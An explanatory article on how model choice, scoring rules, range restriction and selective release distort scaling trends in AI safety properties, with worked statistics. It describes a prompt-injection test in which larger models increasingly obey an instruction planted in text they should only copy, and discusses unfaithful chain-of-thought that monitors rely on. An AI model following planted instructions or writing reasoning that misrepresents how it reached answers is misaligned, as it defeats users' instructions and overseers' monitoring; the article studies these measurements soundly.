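# How the choice of models and tasks distorts scaling trends in AI safety properties

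## Safety scaling trends and the choices behind them

A scaling trend is the change in a measured property of AI models as their size, training compute or general capability rises. The first well-known trends showed prediction error falling smoothly as language models grew. Researchers have since plotted trends for safety properties, such as whether larger models state fewer falsehoods, resist misuse better, or flatter users more. A problem that shrinks with scale needs less dedicated work than one that grows, so it matters whether a reported trend is real.

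Reported trends can disagree even on the same test. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested four families of language models on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave true answers to 37.0% of the questions at 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and to 20.4% at 175 billion. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used a multiple-choice version of the test on 26 newer chat models and found that scores rose with general capability, with a correlation of 0.81 out of a possible 1.

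Both results can be right, because the studies differed in almost every other way. Lin and colleagues compared sizes within a family and had people grade written answers. Ren and colleagues compared models across families and ranked them by ability instead of size. No single difference obviously explains the reversal. Larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version in 2021, so the answer format doesn't explain it. Chat training doesn't explain it either, since Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 among base models, which have only learned to predict text. In a later appendix, Lin and colleagues reported that some newer models were already improving again at the largest sizes. Anthropic's model did so only after training that built in a prompt for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

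### The parts of a trend

Every safety scaling trend depends on the researchers' choice of models, measure of size or capability, questions, scoring rule, and fitted line or correlation.

The model set, meaning the models whose scores enter the analysis, is often tiny. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sorted published safety trends by direction and found that some properties improved with scale, some worsened, and many were flat or mixed. Most of the comparisons involved two to five model sizes within one family. With so few models, swapping one can reverse the result. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash scored 1.71, where higher is worse. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash scored 1.53. A researcher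 who could test only generation 2.5 would have reported that the larger model was more sycophantic, while one who could test only generation 3.0 would have reported the opposite.

Researchers put parameter count, training compute, or a capability score on the horizontal axis. A capability score is a single number for a model's general ability, computed from several ability benchmarks. These measures order models differently. In Ren and colleagues' capability scores, Llama-3 8B Instruct (1.10) is almost level with Llama-2 70B Chat (1.21), a model nearly nine times its size. The choice of measure can also change which models are included, since Ren and colleagues had compute estimates for only 21 of their 26 chat models. A capability score may also partly reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that abilities extracted from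 benchmark results often end up as proxies for size.

The questions and the scoring rule together define the property, and three properties come up again and again:

- Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them.
- Truthfulness is not asserting falsehoods, whatever the model believes. Under the rule that Lin and colleagues used, "No comment" counts as truthful.
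- Honesty is not contradicting what the model itself appears to believe. A model that sincerely repeats a myth is honest and untruthful.

Changing the scoring rule can reverse a trend even when the models, questions and answers stay the same. Small GPT-3 models often gave uninformative answers, which count as truthful. When Lin and colleagues counted only answers that were both true and informative, the score rose from 14.2% for the smallest GPT-3 to 18.2% for the largest, with both middle sizes at 19.3%. The scoring rule also mattered for the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested. When the models wrote out their answers, truthfulness alone had a correlation of 0.33 with capability, compared with 0.73 for a score that also required informativeness.

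The last step is fitting a curve, and research on prediction error shows how much this choice can change the result. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) refitted four published sets of training runs. When extended far beyond the observed range, curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for reaching a given error. Earlier choices also matter. Two influential studies disagreed about whether a larger compute budget should go mainly into model size or equally into size and data, and later work traced much of the disagreement to training settings and to which parameters the researchers counted. Readers often cannot check these choices. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting*, 29 described their evaluation and 17 supplied scores or model checkpoints.

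### Correlation and slope

Papers report most safety trends as one number, such as a correlation or a slope. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) to +1 (a perfect rising line). Spearman correlation does the same using ranks instead of scores, so it measures only whether models higher on one scale tend to be higher on the other. Slope is how many points the safety score changes for each unit of size or capability.

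A high Spearman correlation can go with a negligible slope, because ranks discard distances. Take five invented models and two safety tests:

| Capability score | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 51 | 50 |
| 3 | 52 | 40 |
| 4 | 53 | 70 |
| 5 | 54 | 60 |
| **Spearman correlation** | **1.0** | **0.8** |
| **Slope per unit** | **1 point** | **10 points** |

Test A has the perfect correlation, but its best model is only four points safer than its worst, while Test B has a weaker correlation and ten times the slope. MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures power-seeking and harmful conduct, somewhat resembles Test A. Ren and colleagues found that its scores had a correlation of −0.50 with capability but changed little from model to model. Correlation and slope also both miss a trend that changes direction. Scores of 60, 40, 30, 40 and 60 at five rising sizes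 give a slope of zero and a Spearman correlation of zero, even though the property plainly depends on size.

### Where selection enters

The process can be drawn as boxes joined by arrows. One arrow runs from size to capability, because larger models tend to be more capable, and another runs from capability to the safety score. A fuller diagram would add the training method, which affects both capability and the safety score, and the measurement error that Kearns places between an ability and its observed score. Another box represents selection, meaning whether a given model, question or answer is included in the analysis. Size, capability and the safety score can each affect selection, and the resulting distortion in the trend depends on which of them do.

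If a researcher selects models only by size, for example by testing none below 7 billion parameters, the remaining models are still typical of their sizes. A line fitted to them is sound over that range, even if the correlation changes. Selecting models by their safety scores is worse, because the models included at a given size are no longer typical of that size. Selection can also depend on capability and safety together. If a list admits strong models regardless of safety but weak ones only when they are unusually safe, safety will appear to fall with capability even if the two are unrelated. This is collider bias, a false association created by selecting on something that both traits influence.

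Developers never release some of the models they train, so the models outsiders can test are already a selected group. This may not distort the public trend much if models are held back because of cost, but it will if they are held back because they did badly on safety tests. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting by commercial developers has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes.

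Many released models have no safety scores. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026), almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks "remains sparse". As AI News noted, most cells in the report's table of safety results are empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the benchmarks. Outside evaluators fill some of the gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counts 248 sources of evaluations published after a model's release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. Whether a model has a safety score therefore depends partly on whether outsiders find it interesting, can afford to test it and have enough access to do so.

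Even a careful study can lose models along the way. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) set out to test up to 22 models on four benchmarks of safety in agents, which are models that act through software tools. One model, Qwen3-32B, missed the threshold on R-Judge, which required valid output on at least 90% of the items. AgentHarm and AgentDojo require built-in tool use, and produced scores for 19 and 5 models, respectively. The main comparison leaves out AgentDojo and covers the 18 models with scores on all three remaining benchmarks. The paper documents these exclusions in full, but producing valid output and using tools are themselves abilities, so the 18 models are not a random sample of the 22.

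Researchers also exclude some questions and answers. Lin and colleagues discarded draft questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so one large model's performance partly determined which questions made the test. On InjecAgent, which measures whether an agent resists instructions planted in the data it reads, Wang and colleagues computed robustness only from valid outputs, which made up between 38.7% and 100% of the total, depending on the model. They therefore also calculated how much each score could change if all invalid outputs counted as safe, or all as successful attacks.

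### Three questions that share a plot

Readers can use a chart of safety scores against model size to answer at least three questions. A scientist may want to know how scale affects the property, a regulator how safe the released models are, and a customer how the models on the list compare. A selection that distorts the answer to one of these questions can still be suitable for another.

Suppose a developer trains two small models and two large ones. In each pair, one model scores 40 on a safety test and the other scores 60, so size makes no difference to the average. If the developer then withholds the large model that scored 40, outsiders see small models averaging 50 and a large model at 60. A scientist studying the effect of size would see a false trend, because the ten-point gain comes entirely from the release decision. The scores are still accurate for a regulator assessing the large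 models in use, or for a customer choosing among the three released models.

*Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025) makes the opposite trade-off. It covers only Meta's LLaMA family, to hold the architecture, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) and the pretraining data constant. This is a sensible way to isolate scale but a poor guide to the safety of released models in general, and its authors warn that their conclusions may not carry over to other model families. The Gemini audit compares products that people use, but its authors could not confirm what Google changed in training between generations, so the reversal is weak evidence about the effect of scale itself.

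The customer's comparison is least reliable when models answer different questions, or when the score excludes different answers for different models. A model with 40% valid output and one with 100% are effectively scored on different sets of questions. But if the missing answers are unrelated to model size, the average trend may hold even if the ranking does not.

### Bias and chance

Selection produces bias, an error in one direction that more data of the same kind does not remove. If the example had 2,000 small models and 2,000 large ones, with half of each group scoring 40 and half scoring 60, and developers withheld every large model that scored 40, the false gain would still be ten points. But the estimate would now look precise, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.2 points. Removing the false gain requires the scores of the withheld models, or at least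 some knowledge of how the developers chose which models to withhold.

Chance can raise or lower a correlation, and its effect shrinks as the number of models grows. For two unrelated scores, the standard error of a Spearman correlation is 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models, which gives 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for eighteen. Among their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. Among eighteen models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the eighteen, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about what unrelated scores should produce. The +0.02 is also uncertain, since leaving out a single developer's models moves it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending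 on which developer is left out.

Bias and chance can be hard to tell apart in a real study. Wang and colleagues also correlated R-Judge specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels harmless, with scores on the knowledge test MMLU. The correlation was 0.85 in their first nine models and 0.16 in twenty. Chance alone would not usually produce such a large drop with nine models, so the make-up of the first nine probably contributed too.

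## Evaluating only part of the size range

Few studies cover the whole range of model sizes. Researchers leave out small models that people no longer use or that cannot do the task, and large models that cost too much to run or that developers do not share. Analyzing only part of a variable's range, called range restriction, weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship stays the same. If the relationship is curved, range restriction can also reverse the trend.

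### Why a narrow range weakens a correlation

The classic example comes from personnel testing. An employer gives every applicant an aptitude test, hires only the highest scorers, and later compares their test scores with their job performance. The correlation among those hired is often weak. They all did well on the test, so most of the differences in their performance come from other things. The employer might wrongly conclude that the test was useless for choosing among applicants. The statistician Karl Pearson worked out the mathematics in the early 1900s, and the psychologist Robert Thorndike made it a standard part of personnel selection in the 1940s.

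The same arithmetic applies to AI models. Suppose safety scores follow a straight line against capability, with some scatter, and the correlation over the full range is 0.8. The line then accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in safety scores, and scatter accounts for the other 36%. If an evaluation includes only models whose capability scores are half as spread out, the variance due to the line falls to a quarter of its old size, from 64 to 16, because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The scatter stays at 36. The line now accounts for 16 out of 52, or 31%, of the variance, and the correlation is the square root of that, 0.55.

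In general, if r is the correlation over the full range and u is the restricted spread of capability divided by the full spread, the restricted correlation is

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Evaluating only part of the size range does not change the slope, because the remaining models are still typical of their capability levels, but it makes the estimate of the slope less precise. The standard error is proportional to the scatter around the trend line and inversely proportional to both the spread of capability and the square root of the number of models. A researcher who keeps 7 of 26 models, with 30% of the original spread, gets a standard error more than six times as large as with all 26.

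Both results depend on a linear relationship, even scatter around the line, and selection of models by capability alone. If small models scatter more than large ones, dropping the small ones removes noise as well as range, and the correlation can fall less than the formula predicts or even rise. If the relationship is curved, a fitted slope describes only the part of the curve that the researcher kept. This is common when strong models score near a test's maximum, where the slope flattens because they have little room left to improve.

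### A fixed cut-off and a changing model set

Ren and colleagues used correlations to sort safety benchmarks into those that mostly track general capability and those that measure something else. They said the first group was prone to "safetywashing", in which a developer presents ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

The researchers started with 12 ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and standardized the scores on each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most across models. This sum, the capability score, captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models. The 26 chat models date from 2023 and 2024 and range from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, with a capability score of −7.56, to Mixtral 8x22B, with 4.85. For each safety benchmark, the researchers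 computed the Spearman correlation with the capability score and treated anything below 0.40 as low.

They chose that threshold with two comparisons in mind. Maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82, and the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. But a correlation depends on which models are in the set, so adding or removing models can move a benchmark across a fixed threshold.

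TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.812 is more than double the cut-off. If the capability scores were only 30% as spread out, the formula gives

0.812 × 0.3 / √(1 − 0.659 + 0.659 × 0.09) ≈ 0.385

which is below the researchers' own line. A set that narrow is easy to come by. The seven strongest of the 26 models have about 29% of the full spread, as the published capability scores show. The predictions below apply the formula to those scores.

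| Models kept | Spread relative to all 26 | Correlation with TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 1.00 | 0.81 (observed) |
| All but Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 0.88 | 0.77 (predicted) |
| Strongest 21 | 0.67 | 0.68 (predicted) |
| Strongest 13 | 0.46 | 0.54 (predicted) |
| Strongest 7 | 0.29 | 0.38 (predicted) |

One very weak model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, contributes about a quarter of the variance in capability scores, because variance depends on squared distances from the average.

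These predictions are rough. The formula is for Pearson correlation, and Ren and colleagues used Spearman, though the difference is probably small here. If both scores followed bell curves, converting 0.812 to a Pearson correlation, applying the formula and converting back would give almost the same answer, 0.386. Chance is a bigger problem because, with seven models, the standard error is around 0.4. A real analysis of the top seven could easily find a correlation near zero or near 0.8.

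The cut-off would also misclassify ability tests. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is one of the 12 benchmarks that make up the capability score, and its correlation with that score is 0.807. With 30% of the spread, the formula gives a correlation of 0.38, which is below the 0.40 cut-off, so GSM8K would count as measuring something distinct from capability. It would be better to compare a safety benchmark's correlation with those of known ability tests in the same set of models, since a narrow range lowers all of them.

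Range restriction hides bad trends as well as good ones. Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy got worse as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 on a scale where higher scores are safer. At 30% of the spread in capability scores, the formula gives −0.26, which a reader could mistake for no trend. Widening the range has the opposite effect. Discrim-Eval, which tests whether a model's decisions about things like loans vary with a person's age, gender or race, had a correlation of 0.33, which was classed as low. Testing models with capability scores 24% more spread out would raise the correlation to the cut-off, if the same linear trend held over the wider range.

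Ren and colleagues also reported slopes in a few cases. The TruthfulQA slope was steeper for chat models (38.2) than for base models (30.8). If the relationship is linear, narrowing the set of models would distort this comparison less than the comparison of correlations, though the error bars would be wider.

### When the sign changes as well

The formula never turns a positive correlation into a negative one. If a correlation changes sign between a large set of models and a small one, either the relationship is nonlinear or the researchers or whoever released the data selected models on something besides capability.

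In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that some correlations between benchmarks changed from positive to negative when they included only a subset of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard scored 4,576 models on six ability benchmarks. Across all the models, scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a correlation of about +0.50 with scores on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Among 188 of those models, the correlation was −0.64. All 15 pairs of benchmarks had positive correlations in the full set, but six had clearly negative correlations in the smaller one.

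The paper calls this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups reverses in the pooled data. On that account, among models of similar size, those better at mathematics are worse at reasoning, but larger models are better at both, so the pooled correlation is positive. This could easily happen in principle. For example, three small models might score 10 and 30, 20 and 20, and 30 and 10 on two tests, while three large ones score 50 points higher on each. The correlation would be −1 within each size and strongly positive across all six models.

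However, the paper's own figures fit that account poorly. If size explained the reversal, holding size constant in the full leaderboard should have made the correlation negative. Sha and Zhao did this for the 3,502 models whose parameter counts they could extract, and the correlation between MATH and MuSR fell only to +0.32. When they held size constant among the 188 models, the correlation stayed negative, at −0.63. They also checked seven subpopulations of the leaderboard, including groups of models of similar size, and the correlation was positive in every one. The trade-off among models of similar size therefore appears only within the 188.

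Those 188 models are the ones with public scores on each benchmark's subtasks, and Sha and Zhao note that the set contains too many well-known models and too few obscure ones. Most of the models are also large, with 111 having between 14 and 35 billion parameters and 50 having more than 35 billion. The correlation was −0.68 in the first group and −0.30 in the second. The narrow size range may explain some of the difference from the full leaderboard, but not the change of sign. Sha and Zhao suggest that selection or differences in training style also play a part. Collider bias is one possibility, if some models became well known for their mathematics and others for their reasoning, but nobody has tested this explanation on these data.

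Size seems to explain one of the six negative correlations. The correlation between MATH and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, went from −0.21 to −0.02 when the researchers held size constant. Holding size constant made four of the other negative correlations stronger.

The example covers only ability tests, but the same problem affects safety trends when they are measured against a capability score built from such tests. Sha and Zhao prove that if two tests have a correlation of ρ, no weighted sum of them with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. The limit is 0.87 when ρ is +0.50, so one score can represent both tests quite well, but it falls to 0.42 when ρ is −0.64. A capability score built from MATH and MuSR among the 188 models would therefore be a poor measure of at least one of the two tests, and its correlation with any safety property would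 depend on the weights.

For some pairs of tests, the correlation falls much less when smaller models are excluded. BBH and MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.96 across the leaderboard and 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters. That drop is about what the formula predicts if the larger models have 55% of the full spread. Narrowing the range weakens very strong correlations less because there is little scatter to obscure the trend.

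### Trends that change direction

A straight line fitted to a curved trend can slope up or down, depending on which model sizes a study tests. Suppose a property follows the curve c(x − m)², where x is the logarithm of model size, c is positive, and the curve is lowest at x = m. If a researcher tests evenly spaced values of x with average x̄, the fitted line has a slope of 2c(x̄ − m). The slope is negative if x̄ is below m, positive if it is above m, and zero if they are equal.

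The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, produced real examples of tasks on which larger models score worse, a trend called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes. Entrants had to show the trend on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to rule out any that merely exploited a quirk of GPT-3. Across all the models, training compute ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ arithmetic operations. The tasks were easy for people, and crowd workers agreed with the intended answers on at least 98% of the examples they checked.

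In Memo Trap, one of the winning tasks, the model has to write a sentence that starts like a famous saying but ends with a different word. Larger models were more likely to finish the saying as usual. Another winning task, NeQA, consists of quiz questions with "not" inserted, and many of the larger models answered as though it were absent. In Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision, after seeing examples in which every good bet happened to win and every bad one happened to lose. Larger models picked up the false pattern and judged the bet by its outcome.

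*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) ran the same tasks, with the same prompts and scoring, on Google's PaLM models, which had 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The contest's largest model by parameter count was DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion. DeepMind's Chinchilla had only 70 billion but used slightly more training compute, about 5.6 × 10²³ operations. PaLM 540B had almost twice as many parameters as Gopher and was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than four times as many as Chinchilla.

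On six of the eleven tasks, PaLM's scores fell with size and then rose, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. Scores rose steadily on one task, Repetitive Algebra, and fell through the largest model on only four. The U shapes appear among PaLM's own four sizes, so differences between PaLM and the earlier families do not explain them.

Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. In NeQA, the distractor is answering the question without "not". The smallest models can do neither task and answer at random. Medium-sized models can do the distractor but fail to account for the negation, so they score below chance. The largest models account for the negation and answer correctly. This is still a hypothesis, because the researchers did not measure performance on the distractors separately. If it is right, a study of only small and medium models would find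 that performance declines with scale, while a study of only medium and large models would find that it improves.

Counting six of the eleven tasks as U-shaped overstates the recovery. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on three of the six: Memo Trap, NeQA and Resisting Correction (which asks a model to copy text without fixing its errors). On Memo Trap, scores rose only slightly at the largest size, and the later GPT-4 scored worse than every GPT-3 model. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the best models were close to chance on some tasks. With only four model sizes, one noisy score at the largest size can make a decline look U-shaped.

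Results on Hindsight Neglect are stronger evidence that trends can reverse. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again for GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% for GPT-4. GPT-4 also did well on Into the Unknown, one of the four tasks on which PaLM had kept getting worse. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the earlier models, so differences in training, rather than size, may account for some of the gain.

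The direction of a trend can also depend on the prompt, even when the model sizes stay the same. When Wei and colleagues added a single worked example to each prompt, the trend became U-shaped on three of the four tasks where PaLM's performance had still declined with size, and flat on the fourth. When the example also spelled out its reasoning, performance improved steadily with size on several of the tasks scored by accuracy.

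Prompt Injection, the task most directly about security, showed the opposite pattern. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise a series of sentences and not to follow any instructions inside them. The last sentence contains an instruction, such as a request to list the seven dwarves, which the model should only copy. McKenzie and colleagues measured the error in predicting the correct copy. Very small models did badly because they could not copy the sentences. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute, as models learned to copy, and then got worse in every model series as they became better at following the planted instruction.

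A researcher who tested only models below 10²¹ operations would have concluded that scale protects against prompt injection. Some of the model series in the contest started above that point and show only the decline. McKenzie and colleagues expected susceptibility to these attacks to keep growing with scale unless developers train models to distinguish instructions from other text. Unlike the other tasks, this one is scored on probability instead of accuracy, which could affect the shape of the trend because a model's score can get worse when it becomes more confident in the wrong continuation.

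### Model size and faithful reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, and people who monitor models by reading their reasoning rely on it being faithful. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether larger models reason less faithfully, partly because they covered different ranges of model size.

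Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked models the same questions with and without a chain of thought. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had not needed the reasoning and had written it to fit an answer it would have given anyway. Their measure of unfaithfulness was the percentage of answers that stayed the same. They had also tried more direct tests, such as cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, but used the simpler measure to compare model sizes because it predicted those results well and took less computation.

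"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested one family of unreleased models, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Unfaithfulness fell as the models grew to 13 billion parameters and then rose. The paper concluded that reasoning written after the fact often becomes more common in more capable models, and that smaller models may be the better choice where faithful reasoning matters.

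On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 810 million and 175 billion parameters is about 12 billion, almost exactly at the bottom of the V. If the V were symmetrical and the sizes evenly spaced, a straight line fitted to all the models would be nearly flat. A study that tested only models of 13 billion parameters or more would find that unfaithfulness rises with size, while one that tested only smaller models would find that it falls.

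*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the size comparison on three families of open models. In a version of the Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, unfaithfulness also followed a V, but with its lowest point at about 1 billion. Unfaithfulness generally rose with size in Llama 2, whose smallest model has 7 billion parameters. If Llama 2 also follows a V, all its models are too large to show the left-hand side. The FLAN-T5 models, with 77 million to 11 billion parameters, showed no clear trend.

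Pythia's results on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, show how much the scaling trend depends on the small models. The table gives the percentage of answers that did not change when the model wrote out its reasoning. The second column gives the same percentage after the researchers shuffled the answer options, using the same new order with and without reasoning.

| Pythia model | Original option order | Shuffled option order |
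|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| 160 million | 77.7 | 99.8 |
| 410 million | 90.5 | 78.8 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 | 33.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 25.0 | 26.4 |
| 2.8 billion | 33.2 | 33.0 |

With the options in their original order, the Spearman correlation between size and unfaithfulness across all six models is −0.71, so larger models look more faithful. Among the three largest models alone, unfaithfulness rises with size (8.9, 25.0 and 33.2), so the correlation is +1 and larger models look less faithful. Both results accurately describe the models they cover, but the trend among the three largest disappears once the researchers shuffle the options.

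The left-hand branch has little to do with reasoning either. The smallest Pythia models tend to pick the same letter whatever the question is, so their answers stay the same with or without a chain of thought. This showed up clearly on TruthfulQA, because the version in the experiment always listed the correct answer first. Without a chain of thought, Pythia's 70-million-parameter model scored 100%, while Llama 2 70B scored 42%. After the researchers shuffled the options, the small model scored 26%.

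Bentham and colleagues therefore adjusted the measure for a preference for particular letters. They asked each question again without reasoning, with the options in a new order, and recorded how often the model chose the same letter. They divided the original unfaithfulness score by that rate. The adjustment made Pythia's V much shallower. Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variance in unfaithfulness (R²) before the adjustment and 74% after it.

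Some of that jump comes from the division itself. A model that always answers A has a repeat rate of 100%, so dividing by that rate leaves its score unchanged. An accurate model still picks the correct answer when its position changes, so with four options it repeats the same letter only about a quarter of the time, and dividing by that rate roughly quadruples its score. The adjustment therefore raises the scores of accurate models much more than those of inaccurate ones.

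But the link with accuracy does not depend on the division. In another version of the experiment, the researchers ordered the options differently with and without reasoning, so a fixed preference for a letter no longer produced matching answers. Accuracy then explained 86% of the variance. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Pythia's V disappeared, and its scores were between 22% and 25% at all six sizes, about the rate at which random answers to four options would match.

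Simple arithmetic explains much of the link between accuracy and unfaithfulness. If a model answers 92% of questions correctly both with and without reasoning, the two sets of answers must agree on at least 84% of the questions. Llama 2 70B scored about this well both ways on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, and its unfaithfulness score was 91.9%. Across the three sizes of Llama 2, accuracy with reasoning on that test rose from 72.8% to 83.1% to 91.8%, and unfaithfulness rose almost in step, from 75.9% to 82.9% to 91.9%. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems that were hard for all three models, unfaithfulness fell slightly with size, from 45.7% to 39.4%.

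So the right-hand branch of the V may mean only that larger models can answer more of these questions without written reasoning. The reasoning they do write might still be faithful. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful, and they advise against using unchanged answers as a measure of faithfulness. They could not rerun the models that Lanham and colleagues had used, so those smaller models may have had no preference for particular letters, and their left-hand branch may have been real.

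Other findings conflict. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites another study that linked higher accuracy to lower faithfulness, as Bentham and colleagues did, and two that found larger models generally more faithful. It also notes that in experiments by Lanham and colleagues, one faithfulness score ranged from under 10% to over 60% depending on the task. Such differences could easily outweigh the effect of model size when studies use different tasks as well as different models.

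*Lie to Me* (2026) studies the question in newer models trained to reason at length. Its raw outputs and faithfulness labels are public, so other researchers can recompute any trend without the smallest or largest models.

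## Models that are held back, withdrawn or disqualified

Leaving out small models weakens a correlation without changing the slope, provided the relationship is linear, but leaving out unsafe models changes the slope too. Statisticians call the second practice selection on the outcome, which means keeping or dropping cases according to the property under study or something that depends on it. A developer does this when it holds back a model that failed its safety tests, or publishes results for only the best of several versions. An evaluator can do it by accident when disqualifying models for unusable output, if those models also tend to be less safe.

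### How a safety cut-off flattens a trend

If safety scores rise with capability and a developer releases only models with above-average safety scores, a trend line fitted to the released models will be too flat. Most of the weak models miss the cut-off, and the few that pass lie well above the true trend line. Most of the strong models pass, so the released ones lie only slightly above it.

If capability and safety scores follow bell curves and have a linear relationship, selection on safety multiplies the slope by

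v / (1 − ρ²(1 − v))

where ρ is the correlation among all the models and v is the share of the variance in safety scores left after selection. A slope is the covariance of the two scores (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of capability. Selecting on safety shrinks the covariance to v times its old size. It shrinks the variance of capability by less, because safety accounts for only ρ² of that variance, so the ratio falls.

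Cutting off the lower half of a bell curve leaves about 36% of its variance. With a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is

0.363 / (1 − 0.25 × 0.637) ≈ 0.43

so a property that improves by 10 points per unit of capability would appear to improve by only 4.3. The table gives the share of the true slope that remains after milder and harsher cuts.

| Least safe models removed | Slope remaining if ρ = 0.5 | Slope remaining if ρ = 0.8 |
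|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 61% | 76% |
| 50% | 43% | 61% |
| 75% | 30% | 47% |

Holding back models distorts a strong relationship less than a weak one, because the models scatter less around the trend line and the developer has less variation to select on. If every model were exactly on the line, removing some of them would not move it.

A reader cannot tell from a weaker correlation alone whether the slope is biased. When the developer biases the slope by dropping the less safe half of the models, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.33. It falls to the same value if a researcher drops the less capable half, which leaves the slope unbiased.

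A safety cut-off for release flattens declines in safety as well as improvements. Suppose the average safety of three generations of models falls from 0 to −0.5 to −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each generation. If the developer releases only models that score above 0, the released models average 0.80, 0.64 and 0.53. Outsiders would see a decline of about a quarter of a point when the true decline was a full point.

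Under the formula's assumptions, a fixed cut-off cannot create a trend where none exists or reverse an existing one. But real model sets may not meet those assumptions, and developers may change the cut-off over time.

### What mutual funds show about survivors

Survivorship bias is error from studying only the cases that passed a filter. In the classic example, from finance, companies tend to close or merge mutual funds that perform badly, so a list of surviving funds leaves out many of the failures. In *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (1992), Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann, Roger Ibbotson and Stephen Ross asked whether this bias could explain why funds that had performed well seemed to keep performing well.

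In an invented example, 200 funds have managers with no skill. Each year, the 100 cautious funds are equally likely to beat or trail the market by 1 point, and the 100 risky funds are equally likely to beat or trail it by 10 points. Any fund that trails by 10 points closes. After two years, all 100 cautious funds remain, along with about 25 risky ones that beat the market both years.

The 125 surviving funds beat the market by an average of 2 points a year, although the original 200 only matched it. About 50 risky funds won by 10 points in the first year, and half of them closed after the second. All the first-year winners that survived had won by 10 points again in the second year, so they appeared to have lasting skill. Brown and colleagues used numerical examples to show that this effect could be strong enough to explain the published evidence that past returns predict future ones.

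A training method with unpredictable results is like a risky fund. If outsiders never see its failures, it looks safer than a steadier method with the same average. This can distort scaling trends if large models vary more than small ones. Suppose scores on a safety test are normally distributed with an average of 0 for both groups, and a standard deviation of 1 for small models and 2 for large ones. If developers release only models that score above 0, whatever their size, the released small models average 0.80 and the released large ones 1.60. Large models then appear safer, even though size has no effect on average safety before selection.

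### A rising bar for release

Developers may also raise the safety standard for release with each new generation. In the next example, that standard rises, but safety scores follow the same bell curve in every generation, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Generation | Minimum score for release | Share released | Average, all models | Average, released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
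| 1 | −1 | 84% | 0 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 0 | 1.53 |

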